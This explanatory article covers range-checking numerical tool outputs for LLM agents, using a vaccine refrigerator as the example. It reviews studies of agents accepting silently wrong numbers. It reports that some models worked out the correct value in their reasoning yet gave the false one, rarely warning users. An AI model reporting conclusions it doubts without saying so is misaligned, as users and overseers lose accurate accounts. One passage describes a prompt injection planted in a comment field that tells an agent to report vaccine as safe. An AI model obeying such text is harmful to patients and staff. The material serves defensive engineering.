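# Checking numerical tool outputs against plausible ranges before an LLM agent uses them

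## How does a wrong number reach an agent's reasoning?

A validator is ordinary program code that tests a number against plausible limits before an AI agent uses it. It runs after a tool, such as a sensor, database or calculator, returns the number and before the language model can read it and reason from it. Engineers have long used such checks on measuring instruments and data-entry forms, but their use with AI agents is newer.

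A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the model can request, such as a database query. To request one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the function's name and arguments, and a surrounding program runs the function. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) call this program the harness in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. The tool output is whatever the function returns. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, gives an example in which a call to get_weather with the argument New York returns 72 °F and partly cloudy skies.

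The harness then adds the output to the context, the text the model reads before producing its next step. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model emits a call, the client program runs it and appends the result, and the next request to the model includes the whole history. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, as they work towards an answer or an action. The model has no other way to observe what the tool measured unless it makes another call.

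### A vaccine refrigerator

Suppose a clinic has an agent monitor a vaccine refrigerator. The contents must stay at 2 to 8 °C, according to the *Vaccine Storage Troubleshooting Worksheet* (2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A single exposure to 0 °C or colder can completely destroy a refrigerated vaccine's potency, according to CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026). The vial may look no different afterwards, so staff depend on the temperature record. If the record shows that vaccine got too warm or too cold, they move it to proper storage, label it as not for use, and wait for advice from the manufacturer or the immunization programme before discarding any. The agent reads the temperature every 30 minutes and either logs it or alerts staff.

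The sensor is a DS18B20, a common digital thermometer chip. Its data sheet, Maxim Integrated's *DS18B20 Programmable Resolution 1-Wire Digital Thermometer* (2019), gives a measuring range of −55 to 125 °C. The error stays within ±0.5 °C between −10 and 85 °C and can reach ±2 °C over the full range. At its finest setting, the chip resolves steps of 0.0625 °C. A real clinic would need more than a bare chip. CDC's *Temperature Monitoring Equipment* recommends a data logger with a current calibration certificate and a buffered probe, which is immersed in something like glycol so that opening the door does not make the reading jump.

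Three ranges now apply to the same number, and it is easy to confuse them.

| Range | Limits | What a value outside it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring range | −55 to 125 °C | The sensor cannot have measured it; something else produced the number |
| Plausible range | −20 to 45 °C | The number is probably wrong |
| Target range | 2 to 8 °C | The number may well be right, and the vaccine is in danger |

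The validator uses the plausible range, whose limits are deliberately set well outside the target range. A refrigerator that loses power in a hot room can reach 30 °C, and a validator that discarded that reading would suppress the event the agent is there to report. The limits depend on the building and the equipment; −20 and 45 °C are reasonable here.

On an ordinary morning, with 5.0 °C inside the refrigerator, the reading travels as follows.

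1. The sensor takes a measurement, which needs up to 750 milliseconds at the finest setting, and stores it as a count of sixteenths of a degree: 80.
2. A microprocessor in the logger reads the count over a wire, divides by 16 and sends 5.0 to a database.
3. The database stores a row with the refrigerator's number, the time 09:00 and the value.
4. The agent calls a tool that fetches the newest row. The tool returns a short text: 5.0 °C at 09:00.
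5. The harness appends this text to the context.
6. The model writes in its reasoning trace that 5.0 lies between 2 and 8, and logs the reading without alerting anyone.

By step 5, the agent's context contains the number, a unit and a time, but no record of how the number was measured. A broken sensor or a faulty query could have produced the same number.

### Where the number can go wrong

No thermometer is exact, so a definition of "wrong" needs a tolerance. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on tools that fail without an error message, treats an error as critical when the distance d(o, o*) between the tool output o and the correct output o* exceeds a threshold ε, beyond which the result of the agent's task gets worse. No single ε works for the refrigerator. When the true temperature is 5.0 °C, an error of two degrees in either direction changes no decision, but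 at 8.3 °C, a reading half a degree too low turns an alert into a routine log entry, even though the error is within the data sheet's tolerance.

Larger errors can enter at any stage, starting with the sensor. *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on faulty sensors in smart homes, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that only make its data incorrect. It lists five common data faults: a single stray reading (outlier), a burst of abnormally fast change (spike), a value that stays constant for too long (stuck-at), excessive noise, and slow drift away from the truth. The DS18B20 can also produce a wrong reading when it powers up, because its temperature register holds 85 °C until the first measurement replaces it. If the supply fails for a moment and the microprocessor reads the register too early, the database receives 85.0 °C for a refrigerator at 5.0 °C. That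 value is within the sensor's measuring range, and at the edge of the band where it is most accurate, so only the plausible range for a refrigerator excludes it.

A working sensor can also measure the wrong thing. The CDC warns that a device near the refrigerator's wall, vent or door may show temperatures colder or warmer than the vaccine's. An agent that takes such a reading as the vaccine's temperature is using a wrong number, even if the sensor measured the air around it correctly.

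Transmission errors arise between the sensor and the logger, or between the logger and the database. For example, when a refrigerator has warmed to 12.0 °C, the sensor stores 192 sixteenths of a degree, which is 11000000 in binary. The leftmost 1 stands for eight degrees. If electrical noise on the wire turns that 1 into a 0, the logger receives 4.0 °C, a value in the middle of the target range. The DS18B20 sends a checksum with its data, a byte calculated from the other bytes, so the error is detectable. But the receiving computer has to recalculate the checksum and compare the two, as Maxim Integrated's data sheet explains, and the sensor does not stop a program that skips this step.

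Software mistakes can produce a wrong number even when all the hardware works. The DS18B20 reports temperature only in Celsius, and a clinic in the United States may well convert it to Fahrenheit for its staff. Suppose the logger's software stores 41, the Fahrenheit equivalent of 5 °C, in a column named "temperature", and the programmer of the agent's tool assumes the column is in Celsius. The agent then receives 41 °C and tells staff that the refrigerator has failed and that they should take every dose out of use. The validator doesn't catch the mistake, because 41 is four degrees below its upper limit. If the logger's programmer had instead forgotten to divide the sensor's raw reading by 16, the reading would have been 80 °C, and the validator would have stopped it.

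A wrong number can come from the request as well as from the conversion. Dip and colleagues describe services that ignore a filter if its name is slightly wrong and run the query without it. An agent that misspells the parameter name when asking for refrigerator 3 might get a correct average for all the clinic's refrigerators instead of the value for refrigerator 3.

A database row that was correct when the logger wrote it can be wrong by the time the agent reads it. Suppose the logger loses its network connection just after 02:00, when the refrigerator is at 4.8 °C. At 09:00 the newest row is still the one from 02:00, and fourteen half-hourly readings are missing. If the tool returns the value without its timestamp, the agent gets a seven-hour-old temperature with no indication of its age. An employee can also change a row by accident, for instance by editing the row for refrigerator 3 when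 trying to correct a typing error in the record of refrigerator 2.

Finally, someone may falsify the number. An employee who left the door ajar overnight has a reason to replace 11.4 with 4.9 before anyone looks. Errors from the other causes are accidental, so some will fall outside the plausible range by chance, but a person who knows the limits can choose a false value that passes the check.

### Announced and silent errors

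An agent can recognize some failures because the service returns an error code, the call times out, or the tool reports that a sensor did not respond. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool sets the isError field to true when it fails, and the specification recommends that client programs pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself. The agent can then repeat the call, try another sensor or tell a person.

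A silent error is a wrong tool output that arrives in the right format with no error message. All the refrigerator examples above are silent errors. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls such errors "quiet" and other errors "loud", and mentions a cache that returns an outdated value of the correct type. *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, likewise treats an error as silent when the output is wrong but fits its schema (the formal description of the fields and data types a tool should return). A schema that requires a number accepts both 4.0 and 12.0. In the weather example, the isError field was false, which means only that the tool reported no failure and is not evidence that the 72 was correct.

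The same fault can reach an agent as an error message or as a plausible number, depending on how the software handles it. When a sensor dies completely, one tool returns an error. Another returns the last stored value, which is now out of date. A third returns 0, which in a vaccine refrigerator would mean that the contents are freezing. Programmers often add such defaults to keep a system running, but the defaults replace an error the agent could have read with an ordinary-looking temperature. The agent may or may not notice the problem, since nothing in the output indicates a fault.

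A wrong number is also different from a hidden instruction. The refrigerator's database may have a free-text column for staff comments. If someone enters a comment ordering the agent to report all vaccine as safe, and the tool returns it with the temperature, the model receives an order that its operator never gave. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A false reading of 4.9 contains no order, so the agent still follows its operator's instructions correctly, but from a false premise. Software that searches tool outputs for suspicious text won't flag "4.9", and a range check on the temperature won't detect the injected comment.

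### How one wrong number spreads

Sun and colleagues illustrate a cascade with a household robot whose object detector labels a tomato as an apple. The planner receives that label and plans its next action around the wrong object. In an LLM agent, the cascade runs through text, because each new request contains the earlier history. A number that entered at 09:00 is still in the history at 09:30, along with the conclusions the model has drawn from it.

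Suppose the refrigerator is failing slowly. The 07:30 reading is fine, the agent reads 9.1 °C at 08:00 and alerts staff, and at 08:30 the temperature is higher still. At 09:00 the true value is 12.0 °C, but the flipped bit described above turns it into 4.0. The model writes in its reasoning trace that the refrigerator has recovered, and the agent closes the alert. At 09:30 the agent receives a correct reading of 12.3 °C, which looks like the start of a new event because it follows the false 4.0. CDC's worksheet has a field for the estimated time between the event and the last documented reading in the acceptable range, which helps whoever decides about the doses. The agent enters 30 minutes, but the right answer is two hours. The bad reading has made the agent misinterpret several good ones, and it would continue to do so even if every later measurement were correct.

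The record also gets harder to correct as time passes. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so developers of long-running agents shorten the history. Anthropic's guide describes the usual methods. In compaction, the model summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary, without the tool outputs it judged redundant. A lighter version clears old tool results. Agents may also keep notes outside the context to reread later, or hand part of the work to a second agent that returns a condensed summary. But a summary of the morning might contain only the line "warm from 08:00 to 09:00, recovered". It would omit the 4.0, its timestamp and its place in the series, which could have led the agent to question the recovery later. If the line goes into permanent notes, it can outlast the conversation. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) analyses this problem in models with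 long-term memory, and distinguishes errors that spread through stored memory from those that spread through later questions and feedback.

This is the practical argument for testing a number before step 5. At that point there is only one value to examine, and its unit and timestamp are still attached. An hour later, someone would have to correct the trace, the summary, the notes and the closed alert. The Model Context Protocol recommends testing at the same point. Its security advice for client programs includes the line "Validate tool results before passing to LLM". The only form of validation it spells out is comparing the result with the tool's schema, if the tool has one, so a developer who wants to reject the 85 °C reading has to supply the limits.

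## Do agents notice wrong numbers without a validator?

Choosing those limits takes work that a developer might hope to skip. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about refrigerators, so the model may well recognize 85 °C as absurd without a written rule. Several research groups have tested how often models catch such errors by deliberately giving agents wrong tool outputs.

In an early version of the experiment, from 2024, Sun and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 short arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which changed a digit, shifted the magnitude or flipped the sign. The models often copied the false result and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with working without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped some models a lot. It raised GPT-3.5's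 accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model was asked to reason step by step. All five models are now obsolete, and they had to judge only one output per problem, whereas an agent usually gets its numbers in the middle of a longer job.

### Silent errors in the middle of a task

Kraishan tested that situation with 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading interface and a car. The six models were three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3. In each faulty trial, a program between the agent and its tools interfered with one call and none after it. Sometimes it returned an error message (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter). Otherwise it let the call succeed but changed the content by shifting a number 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing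 a field.

A separate model then read the call, its output and what the agent said next, and judged whether the agent had treated the output as a problem. Over 1,920 trials, agents treated the output as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an explicit error, 58.8% with a silent error and 26.8% with no error. The three kinds of error message produced almost identical rates, although they call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message itself and are much worse at comparing an output with what they should expect, such as noticing that a fuel level exceeds the size of the tank.

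The 58.8% is only a rough measure of how well agents notice wrong numbers. Agents also complained about more than a quarter of the correct outputs, so they would probably have complained about some of the wrong ones even without the errors. The silent errors included lists and text as well as numbers, and Kraishan gives no separate rate for numbers. Some of the changes may also have been impossible to spot. For example, if the true temperature is 5.0 °C, an error of 20 to 60 percent gives a reading of 2.0 to 4.0 °C or 6.0 to 8.0 °C, all within the vaccine's target range.

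The silent errors did little visible damage to the simulated environments. After one, the agent left the environment in the same state as its own fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. But Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads changes what it reports, not what it does to the environment. The refrigerator agent mostly reports, so it could leave its database in the correct state while staff wrongly believe the vaccine is at 4.0 °C.

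### False numbers from a code executor

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used adoption rate as their main measure, the share of runs in which an agent carries a corrupted tool output into its final answer. They tested 14 models with web search, with a second LLM that summarized documents, and with a code executor that ran the agent's Python code. Of these tools, the code executor is the most like a thermometer because it returns numbers.

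Each model received 300 arithmetic problems, such as the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, and wrote code to solve them. A program then replaced every number o in the code's output with a false number o′:

o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100

Here p sets the size of the error in percent, and s is either +1 or −1, so that half the false numbers have the wrong sign. If the correct output is 80 and p is 25, then r is 1.25 and the agent receives 100, 64, −100 or −64. The factor stayed the same for every call within a problem, so running the code again produced the same false result. An agent could still have exposed the fault by asking the tool to print 1, which would have returned, for example, 1.25.

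Agents adopted the false number in 35.5% of runs on average when p was between 1 and 100. They still adopted it in 24.5% of runs when p was between 101 and 10,000, which made the false number at least twice as large as the true one or less than half of it. Without the tool, the models solved 85.3% of the problems on average, but even on problems a model could solve alone, it adopted the smaller errors 33.5% of the time.

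These averages cover models with very different rates. For the smaller errors, Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the false numbers, Gemini 3.7 Flash 8.3% and GPT-5.4-nano 60.4%. Agents adopted false numbers less often when the sign was reversed (14.7%) than when it was correct (56.3%), and they adopted false sums less often (13.0%) than false logarithms (57.1%). Agents seem to reject a number when a rough estimate is enough to refute it.

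An agent cannot estimate a refrigerator's temperature that way. It can reject 85 °C on general knowledge, but it cannot know from its training whether refrigerator 3 was at 4 or 12 °C this morning. In Yang and colleagues' web-search results, adoption of plausible false answers was similarly higher for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%). The arithmetic results therefore probably overstate how often agents notice readings that are wrong but not absurd.

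Errors also compounded when agents used two tools. Six models had to look up a fact, match it to a value in a table and use it in a calculation. They solved more than 98% of these tasks when both tools returned correct outputs and between 20% and 26% when both returned wrong ones.

All of these errors were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images, includes some real errors made by vision tools. In 309 cases, the tool was wrong and the agent had the right answer before calling it. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). That is less than half the rate for the code executor, but these agents could still look at the image, and a model rather than a person judged which tool outputs were wrong.

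### Agents that notice the error and report it anyway

Some agents adopted numbers that they had reason to doubt. When Yang and colleagues gave six of their models the same false results as a statement from the user instead of as code executor output, average adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models were therefore able to reject these numbers. Part of the difference may come from the code executor's prompt, which told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem. The models did not prefer tools over people in general, since with web search they adopted false passages about as often from the tool (75.4%) as from the user (77.4%).

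Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning traces of two Qwen3 thinking models in runs where the models had adopted a false number from the code executor. In many of these runs, the model had worked out the right answer and written it down, then given the wrong one. The smaller model's traces contained the correct value in 73.0% of runs and a remark about some conflict in 87.9%. For the larger model, the figures were 64.2% and 96.0%. The correct values are stronger evidence than the remarks, because the "conflict" label was broad and included comments about formatting or rounding. Only 4.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's traces contained a remark about a conflict, but OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may omit such remarks.

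Of 7,520 final answers that contained a false number from the code executor, only 119 (1.6%) included a warning to the user that the tool might be unreliable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 74 of those warnings.

Yang and colleagues could also detect the error in the internal activations of three open models, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They trained a simple classifier on the activations just after the first tool output, using only runs in which the agent went on to accept the number it received. The classifier scored at least 0.993 at separating correct from false outputs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using this signal to change behaviour was harder. When they shifted Qwen3-30B's activations slightly in the direction associated with false outputs, the rate at which it accepted false outputs fell from 58% to 45%. A larger shift cut the rate to 3%, but the model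 then solved only 10% of problems even with a correct tool.

So a doubt in the trace doesn't protect the clinic's vaccine. The model might write that 4.0 °C is strange half an hour after a reading above 9 °C, and the agent might still close the alert. Someone who read the trace the next day would find the doubt, but the staff on duty would see only a closed alert.

### Asking the agent to check

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. They also measured accuracy with a correct tool, to check whether the instructions made agents reject correct numbers.

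| Instruction | Adoption of false numbers | Accuracy with a correct tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare the result with prior knowledge, the task and any independent result | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| If the result conflicts with these, check it in a substantially different way | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| If the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user | 38.6% | 99.9% |

The instructions to compare and to verify each removed about a quarter of the adoptions without lowering accuracy. The effect depended heavily on the model. The instruction to verify cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption from 60.4% to 31.3% but did nothing for Gemma-4-31B, which stayed at about 20%. In web search, however, the instruction to compare lowered average accuracy when the results were correct from 94.2% to 90.9%, mostly because Qwen3-30B fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Labels marking search results as unreliable also helped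 a little.

Kraishan instructed the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. This had no measurable effect on the detection of silent errors, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test used one prompt and only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result may not hold for other prompts or model families. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may become less effective when an agent has to carry a plan through many steps, whereas Sun and colleagues' models had a single output to judge.

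An agent can check arithmetic by working out the answer another way, but if it queries the database again to check a temperature, it will get the same row. The instruction to verify a temperature is therefore useful only if the agent also has a second sensor or the earlier readings.

### Does more reasoning help?

In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models treated faulty outputs as a problem less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points across all faults. The gap was widest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. Reasoning models were more likely to change their next action after a fault, but they recovered no more often.

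Yang and colleagues found that thinking made two Qwen3 models less likely to adopt the smaller numerical errors. The adoption rate fell from 52.2% to 39.4% in the 30-billion-parameter model and from 37.9% to 19.2% in the 235-billion-parameter model. Thinking also helped the 235-billion-parameter model with the larger errors, but the 30-billion-parameter model adopted slightly more of them with thinking than without, a difference that could be due to chance.

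These results can both be true. Kraishan measured what an agent wrote after receiving the output, so an agent that noticed the error but said nothing counted as missing it. Yang and colleagues measured the final answer, so an agent that silently corrected the error would do well. The tasks also differed. Thinking raised the smaller Qwen3's unaided accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 65.6% to 87.6%, so it more often had a correct answer to compare with the tool's. In a simulated trading account, there may be no answer to work out. Neither study tests these explanations, but if the second is right, thinking longer may not help with the refrigerator, because it does not produce another measurement.

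### When later evidence is correct

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study of how agents revise their beliefs, reports more favourable results. It started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The experimenters replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tool outputs. They did this in 3,175 runs across three models, and 87.5% of the runs that were judged still ended in the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78%.

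The setting explains much of the difference from Yang and colleagues' results. These agents had already shown they could answer the question, and every later search gave them a chance to find the truth, whereas in the code-executor experiment every later call was wrong by the same factor. The measure is also more lenient, because an agent can believe something false for several steps and still receive full credit if its final answer is correct. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent recovered without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually did not notice when fluent text contained wrong evidence.

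Both situations occur in the clinic. If a flipped bit spoils one reading, the next one is correct, and the agent may recover as it did on HotpotQA. But if the logger's programmer forgets to divide by 16, every reading is wrong by the same factor, and asking again will not help. Even after a single bad reading, recovery may come too late. The refrigerator agent acts on each reading as it arrives and has already closed the alert by 09:30, whereas a question-answering agent answers only after the correct evidence has arrived.

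### Correct numbers that models ignore

An agent that disregards a correct reading of 12.0 °C is as dangerous as one that accepts an incorrect 4.0 °C, so making agents more suspicious is not enough. Soni's *ToolFailBench* counts calling a tool and then ignoring its result as a failure in its own right.

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) gave four open models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, correct sensor data and a contradictory statement from the user. For example, the sensor data showed that the user was walking, while the user claimed to be sitting. The motion data consisted of 14 raw features, such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801". Asked to choose among four activities, the models chose the one the sensor data showed in at most 1.6% of cases and the one the user claimed in at least 90%.

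The pattern changed with health readings, which came with a label, a unit and the person's normal value, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute against a baseline of 65. The two Qwen3 models chose the sensor's answer in more than half of the cases and the user's in 15% or fewer. Llama-3.1-8B still chose the sensor's answer in only 5%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models failed to use the raw numbers at all, and one of their control tests supports this explanation over distrust of sensors. Without any contradictory statement, the two models in that test chose correctly in only 28.6 to 40.5% of cases, when guessing among four options gives 25%. The user's sentence was probably the only evidence the models could interpret. This may explain why users had so much influence here and so little in the code-executor experiment, where most models could work out the answer themselves.

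A refrigerator temperature is more like the heart rate than the motion features, so a capable model should interpret it easily. Still, a tool that returns "refrigerator 3: 12.0 °C, normal 2 to 8 °C" is safer than one that returns "12.0", because a model that sees the normal range should be less likely to accept an employee's comment that the refrigerator is fine.

### The model as its own check

Most of these results come from small or mid-sized models. The most capable models that Yang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These received only false search results, on 90 questions, and adopted between 48.9 and 59.3% of the false results. How they would have handled false numbers is unknown. Newer models may well do better, and results in the code-executor experiment varied widely between models, from 4.9 to 60.4%. A developer who wants to rely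 on a model to catch wrong numbers would have to test it with the specific tool, and repeat the test whenever either changed.

The complaints about correct outputs are also a practical problem. Suppose the refrigerator agent performed as Kraishan's agents did on average, and that out of 1,000 readings (about three weeks' worth), 10 were silently wrong. The agent would question about 6 of the wrong readings and 265 of the correct ones, and staff would soon stop paying attention. An agent watching a single temperature would probably raise fewer false alarms, but that would need to be measured.

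There is no good reason to rely on the agent to notice a reading of 85 °C, because comparing it with the upper limit of 45 °C gives the same result every time, whatever else is in the context. The agent is more useful for numbers that pass this check. If the true temperature were 5.0 °C, all of Yang and colleagues' smaller errors would give readings between −10 and 10 °C. These are within the validator's limits, so only something with access to the recent history has a chance of questioning them. An agent's doubts about such readings are useful if a program or a person acts on them.

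## How is a plausible range chosen?

The comparison takes one line of code. Given a lower limit L and an upper limit U, the validator accepts a reading x if

L ≤ x ≤ U

and rejects it otherwise. For the refrigerator, L is −20 °C and U is 45 °C. The difficult part is choosing the two numbers.

Some software for the DS18B20 returns −127 when it cannot reach the sensor. The sensor's measuring range starts at −55 °C, so −127 cannot be a measured temperature. The power-up value of 85 °C is inside the measuring range, and only the plausible range excludes it. A true reading of 12.0 °C is outside the target range of 2 to 8 °C, but it must pass validation so that the agent can raise an alarm. If a developer copied the target range into the validator, it would reject every reading from a refrigerator that was too warm, and the agent would never see them.

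### Where the limits come from

Physical limits give the widest range. No temperature is below −273.15 °C, but this limit rules out hardly any wrong refrigerator readings. Physical limits are more useful for quantities that can only take a narrow range of values. *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations* (Zahumenský, 2004), a proposal to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), lists 0 to 100% for relative humidity and 0 to 360 degrees for wind direction. Such limits can also be too strict. A humidity sensor with a small calibration error may report 101% in fog, which is closer to the truth than many readings that pass the check.

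The sensor's data sheet supplies the next pair of limits. Under Zahumenský's proposal, a weather station discards any raw sample outside the sensor's measuring range before it calculates anything from the samples. These limits are easy to find, but they describe the sensor, not its surroundings. A DS18B20 can measure the temperature of boiling water, so its range is little help in judging a refrigerator reading. An instrument's calibration may also cover less than its full range. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System's ocean-temperature manual (U.S. IOOS, 2020) lets operators mark as suspect any value that the hardware can produce but the calibration does not cover.

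Experts can choose tighter limits from what they know of the setting. For air temperature, Zahumenský suggests −80 to 60 °C, which is meant to be broad enough to apply at any site in any season. Yet the coldest temperature on record, according to WMO (2020), is −89.2 °C, measured at the Vostok station in Antarctica on 21 July 1983, 21 years before the proposal. A station using the suggested limits would have labelled that correct reading "erroneous". Zahumenský offers the numbers only as possible values, so an Antarctic station could choose others, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

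Limits that depend on place and season can be much narrower. The U.S. IOOS manual quotes a global range of −2.5 to 40 °C for sea water, and gives 12 to 18 °C as an example of a spring range at a single site. A spring reading of 30 °C at that site would pass the global check but fail the local one. In a hospital, the limits may depend on the patient. A body weight of 4 kg is normal for a newborn and impossible for an adult, so a program that checks weights needs the patient's age, and it will apply the wrong limits if the recorded age is wrong.

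The refrigerator could have seasonal limits too. Without power, it warms towards the temperature of the room. In a room heated to 21 °C it should not reach 30 °C, so the clinic could lower U from 45 to 30 for the winter. That would catch the Fahrenheit mistake that the present validator lets through, because 2 to 8 °C is 35.6 to 46.4 °F, which is entirely above 30. But someone would have to remember to raise the limit again before summer. In a heatwave the room may reach 35 °C, and the winter limit would then reject a true reading from a failed refrigerator.

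### Limits learned from past data

A program can also calculate limits from old readings. This is common in machine learning, where companies retrain models on new data every day and have too many columns for anyone to write limits by hand. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a system at Amazon that scans a table and suggests rules for each column. For a column of numbers, it can suggest a rule that accepts only the range already observed. A person makes the final choice, because a suggested rule may not hold for future data.

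For example, suppose the refrigerator's readings lie between 3.1 and 7.4 °C in its first three months. A program that used these as limits would reject the first reading of 12.0 °C. More history helps only if it includes some failures. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) learns checks from earlier runs of the same data pipeline. It substantially outperformed commercial tools on 2,000 real pipelines, and it can work with as little as seven days of history. A week may be enough to learn what a routine delivery of data looks like, but it is unlikely to include a breakdown that happens once in five years.

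Using quantiles has a related problem. A developer could set L so that 0.05% of past readings lie below it, and U so that 0.05% lie above it. The clinic's agent takes 17,520 readings a year, so if the next year were just like the last, these limits would reject 17 or 18 readings even if every one were correct. The rejected readings would be the coldest and warmest of the year, which staff most need to see.

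*Auto-Validate* (2021) tested automatically suggested rules, with no person reviewing them, on production data. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation raised false alarms on more than 90% of the text columns, and Deequ, the public version of Amazon's system, did so on more than 20%. These percentages don't carry over to temperatures, since a rule for text may just list the values seen so far. In both cases, though, false alarms come from rules that fit the old data too closely.

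Fixed limits also go out of date. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, a paper on data checks at Meta, give a formula for limits that move with the data. If Q is a statistic that a program calculates once a day, the acceptable range for today's Q is

(mean of Q over the last 7 days) ± z × (standard deviation of Q over the last 7 days)

where z sets how strict the check is. Let Q be the refrigerator's highest temperature each day, and suppose the last seven values are 5.8, 6.0, 6.1, 5.9, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.0 °C. With z = 3, today's maximum has to lie between about 5.6 and 6.4 °C. An employee who held the door open while unpacking a delivery could easily push it to 7.

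If the last of the seven values were 85 °C because the sensor briefly lost power, the mean would rise to 17.3 °C, the standard deviation would rise to about 28 °C, and the range would widen to roughly −66 to 100 °C. For the next week, another 85 °C reading from the same fault would pass the check. A median would be less sensitive to the error, since it is 6.0 °C with or without it, but it would not help with a sensor that had been drifting for months.

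Any limits learned from uncleaned data carry this risk. Stochastic Solutions' *TDDA constraint generation and verification* warns that a program may miss a rule that users need because the original data already broke it. The guide recommends testing the rules on other data to see whether they catch bad values and let good ones through. That data should come from a different source if possible. Shankar and colleagues point out that the data set aside for testing a model often contain the same corruption as its training data. In the clinic example, a second month of readings from the same faulty logger would seem to confirm the wrong limits.

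### Fewer false alarms, more misses

The false alarm rate, α, is the share of correct readings that the validator rejects, and the miss rate, β, is the share of wrong readings that it accepts. Widening the range lets through every reading that passed before and possibly some that failed, so α can only fall or stay the same, and β can only rise or stay the same. If the limits are badly placed, shifting the whole range may lower both rates, but after that, lowering one raises the other.

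To put numbers on this, suppose that corrupted readings are equally likely to fall anywhere in the sensor's measuring range, which is 180 degrees wide. The miss rate is then the width of the plausible range divided by the width of the measuring range:

β = (U − L) / 180 = 65 / 180 ≈ 36%

Each extra degree at either end adds about 0.6 percentage points.

| Accepted range | Miss rate | Correct readings it would reject |
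|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 °C | 3% | Every reading that should raise an alert |
| −5 to 20 °C | 14% | A refrigerator without power in a hot room |
| −20 to 45 °C | 36% | Very few |
| −55 to 125 °C | 100% | None |

Real faults do not produce evenly spread readings, so the 36% is only an illustration. If the logger's programmer forgets to divide by 16, the validator rejects every reading from a refrigerator that is actually above 2.8 °C. If the logger sends Fahrenheit, the validator accepts every reading from a refrigerator between 2 and 7.2 °C. The miss rate depends on the fault as much as on the range, so a developer who has only one overall figure should ask which faults went into it.

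The best compromise depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the share of readings that are wrong, the average cost per reading is

p × β × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × α × (cost of a false alarm)

A high upper limit, U, is safer for the refrigerator. If the agent accepts a false 30 °C, an employee checks a refrigerator that is fine. If it rejects a true 30 °C, the clinic may lose its whole stock of vaccine, unless the rejection alerts someone. A false 5 °C from a warm refrigerator is just as harmful, but no choice of U will exclude it.

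### What a pass is worth

Even a validator with a tiny false alarm rate can reject more correct readings than wrong ones, because correct readings are much more common. In an invented example, a health service has 57 refrigerators like the clinic's, which together produce about a million readings a year, 1,000 of them corrupt. The validator catches 40% of the corrupt readings and has a false alarm rate of 0.05%, so it rejects 400 corrupt readings and about 500 correct ones.

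| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Passed | 600 | 998,500 | 999,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose 1,000 of a million sensor readings are corrupt, and the validator rejects 400 of them along with about 500 correct readings. Only 44% of the rejected readings are wrong, and 600 wrong readings still reach an agent. If the sensors were ten times more reliable, with 100 corrupt readings in the million, the validator would catch 40 and still reject about 500 correct ones, so only 7% of its rejections would be right.

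The same arithmetic gives a general rule. The share of all readings that are wrong and pass is p × β, and the share that are correct and pass is (1 − p) × (1 − α). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a reading is wrong, given that it passed:

odds after a pass = p / (1 − p) × β / (1 − α)

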